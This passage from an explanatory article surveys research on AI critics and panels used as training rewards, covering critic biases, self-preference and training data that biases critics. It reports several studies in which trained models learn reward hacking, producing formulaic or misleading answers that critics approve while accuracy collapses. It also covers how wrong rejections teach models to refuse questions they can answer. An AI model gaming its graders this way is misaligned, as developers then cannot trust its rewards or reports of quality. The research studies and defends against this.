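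In a July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues tested whether stronger critics are less biased. They swapped the order of the two responses in LLMBar's difficult comparisons. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest critic, changed its verdict 32.0% of the time, while the MiniMax models changed theirs 11.7% to 14.7%. When they added a harmless but useless passage to a response, the bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

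Across the eight critics, the more accurate ones tended to change their verdicts less often (a correlation of -0.957), though all these tests used one dataset. Using a stronger model doesn't seem to protect against every bias. In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest formatting bias, well above that of Llama 3.3 70B.

Soumik found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04, but that test used two identical responses. A critic that calls identical responses a tie can still be swayed by order when the responses differ. Order can also push its verdict towards the first response in some cases and the second in others, which would leave its average bias near zero.

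Position bias is the easiest to cancel, because it takes only one critic judging each pair in both orders. On LLMBar, however, counting conflicting verdicts as ties lowered accuracy for all five of Soumik's critics, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because one response in each pair is always better and a tie counts as wrong.

### Preference for a critic's own work

Self-preference is a critic's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure, because a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers out of 10. The researchers treated answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

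Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer when comparing answers from two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of -0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

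Some of these scores mean little, because seven of the models were poor judges even when one answer was clearly better. Of the other 13, six favoured their own work, four favoured other models' work and three had scores within 0.08 of zero. The definition of equal quality also depends on two AI models whose scores correlated at only 0.658. When human experts grouped a deliberately difficult selection of answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

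The baseline doesn't fully separate self-preference from general preferences, such as one for long answers, although the researchers designed it to do so. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so the baseline mainly measures how often the critic makes a firm choice. A critic that writes long answers and likes long answers would still score positive, even if it couldn't recognise its own work. This matters less for training, because both kinds of preference reward text that resembles the critic's own.

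In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies greatly overestimated self-preference. Critics often chose their own wrong answers, but a critic that can't solve a problem may be guessing. To test this, the researchers replaced the critic's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the critic was just as likely to choose the replacement, it wasn't favouring itself.

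On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect across 37,448 evaluations. The remaining 10.4% was most consistent in the Qwen2.5 models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62.0% probability of being the better answer, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The method may miss a preference for a whole model family, because the substitute answer could come from a related model.

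In an ordinary comparison between models, a mixed panel dilutes self-preference because each critic favours a different author.

### Relatives of the trained model

A critic related to the trained model may favour the responses closest to their shared style, and adding a second related critic can change which response the panel prefers. Suppose response A is 0.3 points better than response B, but each related critic adds 0.6 points to B for its style. With one related critic in a panel of three, B's average score rises by 0.2 and A still wins. With two, it rises by 0.4 and B wins. The two related critics have different names but make the same error, which favours habits the trained model already has.

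Models can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a bias that arises when a critic judges a model trained on examples that the critic or a related model wrote. The critic and the writer of the examples can be the same model or belong to the same family, or one can be derived from the other. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, critics favoured models trained on such examples, and the bias was harder to detect than previously known ones. A developer could therefore exclude the trained model's own family from the panel and still include a critic related to it through training data, if another company's model wrote the examples for an earlier stage of training.

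Critics may have only a small direct preference for related models. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A critic's character changed its scores, but critics only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a model family with the author also didn't help critics recognise the author's character. But a critic can still approve a related model's mistake, without recognising or favouring that model, if it would have made the same mistake itself.

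## Training against a panel until its scores mislead

A panel can prevent reward hacking if enough of its critics reject the bad answers that others wrongly accept. Researchers test whether this happens by training a model for a long time and comparing its reward with a better measure of quality, such as an answer key. Overoptimization is the form of reward hacking in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls. (Wrongly rejecting good answers does a different kind of damage.)

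### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. In most experiments, each of the five had 44 million parameters. They were trained on the same data and differed only in a random seed, which set the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

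They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean with a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j\Big)^2$$

In best-of-K selection with K up to 12,500, which allows more overrating than choosing from a handful of responses, the ensembles reached a gold score about 30% above that of the average single reward model. With noisy labels the gain was about 75%, but the mean rule eventually began to choose worse responses as K grew, while the other two rules did not.

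In reinforcement learning, using the panel's minimum score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization. Adding a small penalty on drift from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it with no noticeable drawback. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which considerably limited the trained model's improvement.

These errors were the kind that ensembles handle well. With noisy labels, training on the mean of the five scores increased the variance among them about 2.5-fold, so the model was finding responses that only some of the reward models overrated. With the disagreement penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%.

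In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles whose members had less in common. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, with different random starting weights and different samples of text, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare five reward models built on the same pretrained model with five each built on a different one.

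When a single reward model chose the best of K summaries, its choices beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble whose members also differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. The grader was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A second grader, PaLM 2, also favoured the more varied ensemble on summaries, but its judgements of helpfulness in dialogue showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

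Varied pretraining helped because reward models built on the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same responses. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But the responses that one model scored highest also got high scores from models that shared its pretraining run, and much lower scores from models that didn't. Fine-tuning teaches a reward model to score text that resembles its training examples, so its scores for unfamiliar text probably depend more on what it learned in pretraining.

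Even in the varied ensembles, all the members shared some preferences. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the responses no longer resembled their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this by proving that training on an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the model that best fits the biased average.

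The rule for combining scores made little difference in these experiments, and the mean usually performed best or close to it. Coste and colleagues found a different result with noisy labels, where much of the error was specific to individual panel members and a cautious rule could catch it.

### A panel that rewarded wrong answers

Critics from different companies should have less in common than reward models built to one recipe. Rentschler and Roberts put such critics on a panel and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The reward was the log of the probability that the critic gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" In the first experiment, the critic was the model being trained, with its current weights.

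Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a model trained with the answer key. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well when used as the critic. With two other small critics, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to fall.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued the self-graded run long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problem, but the critic still approved it. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question.

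To prevent the collapse, they added three frozen critics (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo) and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. This would have been very unlikely if any of the four critics had firmly rejected the answers, because one very low log-probability would have pulled the average down sharply. The model had found a style of reasoning that scored well with critics from several companies.

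This wasn't a strong panel, though. One member was the trained model, and another was SmolLM3, which had already given misleading rewards when used alone. The experiment shows that mixing model families isn't enough to prevent a collapse, but it doesn't show that a panel of better critics would also fail.

Showing the critic some correct answers did work. When the self-critic's prompt included the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long run. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

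Surprisingly, 1% was nearly enough, perhaps partly because of the logarithm in the reward. Suppose that when the critic has the answer, it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a correct response and 0.001 for a wrong one. The rewards are then -0.01 and -6.9. When the critic doesn't have the answer, a trick that raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 gains only about 0.1. One problem with a known answer can therefore cancel the trick's gains on about 70 others. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would remove most of this difference, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out.

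Stopping early also avoids the collapse, but a developer needs a measure of accuracy to know when to stop.

In one experiment, researchers put the correct answer in the model's prompt during training and a wrong one there at test time. Models rewarded using the answer key, or by a critic asked "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained. When the critic instead judged whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the model solved over 80% of the test problems despite the wrong answers in its prompt.

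Training can also combine the two kinds of reward. A model trained on the answer key alone averaged 62.1% accuracy on eight reading-comprehension datasets. Adding a critic's reward for sticking to the given text lowered that average to 57.0%. But it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, a test the model had not trained on, in which the text contradicts common knowledge.

### How much a stronger critic helps

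A critic might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is much more capable than the model it trains. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations. He trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K in 12 pairings, each with a single frozen critic that did not see the correct answers.

Wang measured how badly a critic was fooled with

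$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where $F$ is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts and $F_0$ is that share before training. If a critic accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, $h$ is 0.5. The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Critic | Wrong answers accepted before training | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Typical step at which $h$ reached 0.5 |
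|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | Reached in 1 of 4 runs |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 44 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 19 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 25 |

Within each family, the larger critic accepted fewer wrong answers. Size mattered less across families, since the three critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of them. Critics that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less (a correlation of -0.69 over the 12 pairings).

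The critic's size relative to the trained model seemed to matter less. A 3-billion-parameter critic is about six times the size of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while a 7-billion-parameter critic is about five times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Yet $h$ reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner with the 3-billion-parameter critic. If relative size were decisive, it should have taken at least as long as with the larger critic. Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

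None of the 12 pairings improved accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points when the model gave its most likely answer. Training the larger model on the answer key improved it by 5.4 points. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points in the two pairings with the Qwen2.5-3B critic, mostly because the samples moved closer to the model's most likely answer. Rentschler and Roberts measured accuracy on training problems as the model worked through them, so part of their rise from 30% to 90% may have the same cause.

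The wrong answers that fooled these critics were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, every step was correct except the final sum. Wang also tested such answers on a Llama critic that was not used in training. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 critic rarely fooled it, but those that had fooled the larger two sometimes did. A second critic from another model family would therefore have caught many of these mistakes. But the model had learned to fool only one critic, and training against both would reward answers that fool both.

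Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong critic on open-ended medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B checking the rubric, and evaluated the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training critic had newly marked as met but all three panel members rejected.

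With the weak critic, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong critic, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak critic made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one. It is a bad sign for panels that both critics made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

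Even the evaluation panel reversed its preference when the researchers removed the rubric. With the rubric, the three panel members preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong critic to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and training had made answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. A rubric like this leads every critic to overlook the same faults, whichever company built the critic. The verdicts without a rubric may also be wrong, but they are fairly convincing because critics often favour long answers and here they preferred the shorter ones.

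*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones. This raised the scores that a stronger critic gave by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. The method can't make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Critics that reason before judging

A critic can also become stronger by reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small critics that reason first with ones that don't, all trained on preferences from GPT-OSS-120B. Models trained with the non-reasoning critics easily learned to exploit them. Training with the reasoning critics apparently succeeded, since the resulting models scored well when GPT-OSS-120B graded them.

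However, the models earned those scores by writing responses that misled the graders, and these responses also did well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark scored by an AI critic. A reasoning critic may thus block the easy exploits and leave those that work on many critics. A second AI critic, even a stronger one, can therefore confirm a gain that isn't real.

### Which flaws training finds

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a critic known biases and observed when the model began to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks, adding 0.5 to the critic's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a certain layout. This bonus is like a bias shared by every critic on a panel.

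The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for training to reinforce it. Timing depended on how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The model began exploiting features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones by step 116. The odds of self-praise were roughly half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until step 460 or later. This suggests that a model should easily learn to exploit a shared preference for long answers, because good answers are often long.

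Some biases did more damage than others. Training with the unbiased critic raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a critic biased towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model exploited two other biases on this task, but training with those critics still raised its score slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a model first exploits the flaw that it often produces and is often rewarded for. It also reports that exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. GRPO's advantage formula may explain why difficulty matters. If the critic accepts one response out of eight, its advantage is 2.47. If the critic accepts six, each gets only 0.54. The model rarely writes a correct answer to a hard prompt, so a single accepted response is more likely to be wrong, and training reinforces it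 strongly.

### Limits on how far the model may move

The usual safeguard, the drift penalty, also limits what the model can learn, and some developers have dropped it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, propose a limit of a different kind. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model's weights would lose most of the gain. Good answers should be less fragile. Their method therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward $J$:

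$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply the reward changes with the weights $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient at the current weights and again a small step away, then uses the difference to move the weights towards regions where the reward changes less steeply. In one experiment, this increased the time for a weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

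The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-1.5B as a critic to score solutions from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| AI critic, no limit | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI critic, drift penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI critic, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Answer key, no limit | 52.1% | 72.9% |

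The 0.5-billion-parameter results with trained models are averages of three runs. The larger model was run only once, but the gap between 1.9% and 67.8% is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs.

In this experiment, the critic had the correct answer to every problem, yet the larger model's accuracy still collapsed without a limit. This seems to conflict with the finding that showing the critic 10% of the answers was enough. The critics in the two experiments differed in size and in how they gave their verdicts, so the conflict has several possible explanations. An answer key helps only if the critic uses it. Where a simple program can compare the final answer with the key, using one is safer than relying on a weak critic.

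The gradient also grew as the exploitation began, so developers could monitor it as a warning sign without labels. It won't reveal every case, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour wrong answers that sit in a flat region of the reward. A shared preference for long answers might create such a region, because many different long answers would earn the bonus and small changes to the weights wouldn't remove it. They tested the penalty only with single critics and reward models, not with a panel.

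### What carries over to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and many used school mathematics, which the best current models solve easily. But mathematics lets researchers see the collapse. If Rentschler and Roberts had trained their model on essays, they would have seen only a smoothly rising reward.

The experiments therefore show that a mixed panel can fail, but not how soon a frontier panel would. The critics in Wang's study accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training began, and a frontier critic would accept far fewer on the same problems. The only direct evidence on larger models comes from Mahmoud and colleagues. When they increased the trained model from 7 to 32 billion parameters and kept the weak critic, the share of wrongly credited criteria grew about as much as it had with the smaller model, whereas replacing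 the critic with a stronger one helped far more.

Frontier developers may not have a critic more capable than the model they are training. Only one of Wang's 12 pairings used a critic smaller than the trained model, and the two were about equally good at the problems. That critic ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, but it had been a poor judge from the start.

Open-ended tasks are also harder to judge than arithmetic. A critic that can solve a mathematics problem can check an answer against its own, but it has no such check for an essay. Developers can mix open-ended tasks with problems that have answer keys, and Rentschler and Roberts showed that a few known answers can stabilise training when all the problems are of the same kind. But none of these studies tested whether known answers in mathematics would stop a model from exploiting its critics on essays.

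## How a panel's wrong rejections pass to the trained model

Wrong rejections can do lasting damage when they fall mostly on one kind of question, because the model may learn to stop answering questions of that kind. They have usually seemed milder than wrong acceptances because a model can raise its reward by learning which bad answers a critic accepts, but gains nothing when a critic rejects good ones.

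### When wrong rejections only slow learning

Random rejections do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports coding experiments in which the researchers deliberately corrupted the rewards. With 5% of faulty programs accepted, the trained model's best average test score was 0.892 when 5% of correct programs were rejected and 0.896 when 50% were rejected. Each setting was run only once.

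Models can also work around rejections that follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector fail. Both models still improved, but later than usual. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects everything in one subject, the model can't learn that subject.

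### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

In those arithmetic experiments, the model could give the same answer in another form. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied a task where the easiest way to avoid rejection is to stop answering. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the critic was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three collections (TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open), and they tested the models on about 750 others.

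Five critics with 8 to 13 billion parameters estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing an answer key. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B critic accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' PopQA answers, including a third to a half of the wrong ones. Models trained with this critic learned to answer nearly every question. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it was trained with the answer key.

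To teach the models to abstain, the researchers raised each critic's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. For the Qwen critic judging Llama on PopQA, the thresholds were 0.94 and 0.98. Some runs used a more lenient threshold, at which a critic accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so a critic that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 - 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones, no matter how much factual knowledge it has. It can still differ from other critics in which right answers it rejects.

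### The lost capitals

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the Qwen critic at its strictest setting rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold.

Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all the present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about, so training had not erased most of this knowledge.

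With four different critics at this setting, Llama refused to name 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Qwen2.5 refused to name 53% to 82%. Strictness alone explains part of this. When the researchers graded with the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that the models abstained about as often as they did with the critics, Llama refused 50% and Qwen2.5 refused 19%.

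The trained models also applied the critics' tendencies more uniformly than the critics did. When Llama gave the right capital, the OLMo critic rejected it 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. After training with this critic, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals it had known, but only 5% of the present-day ones.

GRPO's advantage formula helps explain why rejections have such a strong effect here. Suppose the model answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once, and the critic rejects "Rome". "I don't know" then gets the same advantage as a single accepted answer would, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the reward of 0.5 for abstaining and the reward of 1 for an accepted answer. If the model could not abstain, all eight responses would score 0 and it would learn nothing from the prompt.

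Models can abstain too much even when the verdicts are right. *KARL* (2026) describes models that abstained heavily early in training, after which every response in a group was the same and learning stopped. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports fewer false refusals after adding a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, but a developer has to know which questions are answerable to apply it.

### Changing only twelve verdicts

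To test whether the rejected training answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the critic with a fixed list of verdicts copied from the Mistral critic. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state capitals that each model had answered correctly in training. The table shows how many of the unseen former-state capitals the models refused, averaged over two runs.

| Training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
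|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejected answers among 750 questions were enough to make Llama stop giving most of the answers in the category. The 31% in the top row is the average of two runs, at 9% and 54%, so Llama sometimes stopped giving many capitals even when none of the twelve was rejected.

The researchers repeated the test with Llama at the lenient setting, using verdicts copied from the Qwen critic. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. The three runs in the first group ranged from 0% to 13%, and those in the second from 79% to 100%. Because the gap is so large and only the twelve verdicts were changed, they almost certainly caused the difference.

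Real critics gave less consistent results at the lenient setting. Llama refused 42% of the questions about former-state capitals after training with the Qwen critic and 38% with the Mistral critic, compared with 4% to 5% after equally strict random rejections. But individual runs with the Qwen critic ranged from 10% to 68%, and Llama refused only 3% with the Gemma critic and 7% with the OLMo critic.

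### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

A developer looking at overall results would probably choose the lenient setting. With the Qwen and Mistral critics, Llama earned 81 to 82 points out of 100 on new questions there, about the same as at the default threshold, but gave a third as many wrong answers.

Refusing to name these capitals hardly affects such a score. The ordinary test set of 750 questions contained only 11 capitals of former states that Llama could name correctly. Refusing one loses half a point of reward, so refusing all 11 lowers the score by about 0.7 points out of 100. In the lenient test, rejecting the twelve training answers lowered the score by 2.6 points. This was more than the researchers had expected, but a developer with only one of the two runs would have no other score to compare with.

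Abstention rates are no more informative. Out of every 100 new questions, models trained with strict critics refused to answer 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. The critics mostly changed which questions the models refused.

Yue and Vance recommend counting a critic's rejections by question category before training, which doesn't require labels. They counted how many answers the critics rejected in each category, using only answers that the untrained model gave in at least 31 of 32 samples. About 90% of those answers were right. They also recommend breaking down refusals by category after training.

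A count of wrong rejections singled out questions of the form "In what country is X?", where the critics rejected 62% of the right answers that Llama was sure of. On 2,569 new PopQA questions, Llama models trained with strict critics refused 83% of the country questions they had previously answered correctly and consistently. The figure was 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

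The count is only a rough guide. At the lenient setting, it barely predicted which categories Llama would refuse (a rank correlation of 0.14), and the country questions were affected no more than under random rejections. The count's usefulness also depends on the choice of categories. Capital questions had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds studied, 18%, because most were about familiar countries, so a developer using those ten categories would have missed the questions about former states.

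*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, also recommends reporting results by category. It cites a study in which models trained on their own majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

### What a panel changes

Adding critics helps only if some of them accept the answers that others wrongly reject. On PopQA, Yue and Vance found that when one of four critics rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Much of this overlap is due to strictness, since each critic rejected about half of the right answers. Even if the critics had erred independently, at least two of the other three would have shared a wrong rejection roughly 45% of the time for Qwen2.5's answers and 63% for Llama's. The observed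 rates were considerably higher.

The researchers then trained models on the majority verdict of five critics, adjusted to accept 35% of answers. The panel rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for Qwen2.5 and 10 for Llama. After training, Qwen2.5 refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 95%. The panel was therefore no better than a single critic at preventing these refusals.

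This happened even though the panel was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong answer from Llama, the panel would rank the right one higher 90% of the time, compared with 82% to 87% for its members. For Qwen2.5's answers, the figures were 96% for the panel and 90% to 94% for its members.

But a more accurate panel doesn't have to be as strict. Yue and Vance also adjusted the panel to accept as many wrong answers as single critics did at their 50% setting. It rejected only two of the twelve former-state answers for Qwen2.5 and four for Llama, while the single critics had rejected between four and eight. The researchers didn't train models with this looser panel. In their other runs, models trained with critics that rejected at most two of the twelve lost no more than 12% of the category, while those trained with critics that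 rejected four to six lost between 5% and 65%. With the looser panel, Qwen2.5 might therefore have kept most of the capitals, but the effect on Llama is hard to predict.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger critic, avoided the problem. It taught models to abstain without a raised threshold, and those models never refused to name a capital they had known before training. The same was true of the Qwen critic when it could see the correct answers, but the refusals returned when it was tightened to accept only 35% of answers.

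### Verdicts on single answers

Verdicts that follow no visible pattern barely affect a model's answers to new questions. Yue and Vance rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no model could infer. After training, 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions were ones that earned a reward. On new questions, the share was 35% to 36%, as expected by chance.

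They compared several kinds of grading error by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| Grading error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other critics reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers, including those that all critics accept | 26% |
| Rejecting the right answers that a strict critic rejects | 26% |
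| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers in eight categories | 77–87% |

Errors that critics share carried over to the trained model more often (26%) than errors specific to one critic (9%). This is the most important difference for panels, because the shared errors are the ones that remain when critics are combined in a panel.

Correct verdicts on single answers didn't help much on new questions either. For comparison, the researchers had the untrained model answer each question 32 times and abstain as often as the trained model did, on the questions where its answers agreed least. Models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. The grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

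### Rewarding the model's own vote

Because so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a reward that didn't depend on it. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned it.

Across 18 runs, models trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key (95% confidence interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Qwen2.5 models refused 9% of the former-state capitals and Llama models refused 11%, compared with 82% and 98% with the strict Qwen critic. Part of this advantage comes from leniency, because the models refused 24% and 59% when the researchers required all 32 samples to agree.

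The answer key also had faults, so matching it means less than it might seem. On NQ-open, scoring against the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording didn't match the listed answers. These rejections were spread over all kinds of questions, and four of the six Qwen2.5 runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to everything. Sonnet as the critic scored an average of 2.0 points higher than the model's own vote.

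With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the method scored 3.4 points below training with the answer key because the model was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed, the answer was right only 47% of the time, so training rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right. The model then abstained on just 12% of new questions. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but choosing that number takes labelled questions. With 100 labelled questions, estimates of how many samples had to match for this model's answers to be right half the time ranged from 15 to 31.

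Gupta and Joshi describe majority-vote training that collapsed over longer runs. In one case, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training began and stopped after 120 steps, so their results don't show whether their version would stay stable in a longer run. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, so it can't find a majority among 32 essays on the same subject.

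### Where other checkers' rejections fall

Other studies have found that wrong rejections are common and unevenly spread. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Differences in language, formatting and notation caused most of the errors. Early in training, the checker accepted no answer to 50% of the problems, while two AI models accepted none for 35%. As a remedy, the researchers had a small critic recheck the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened training by 6%.

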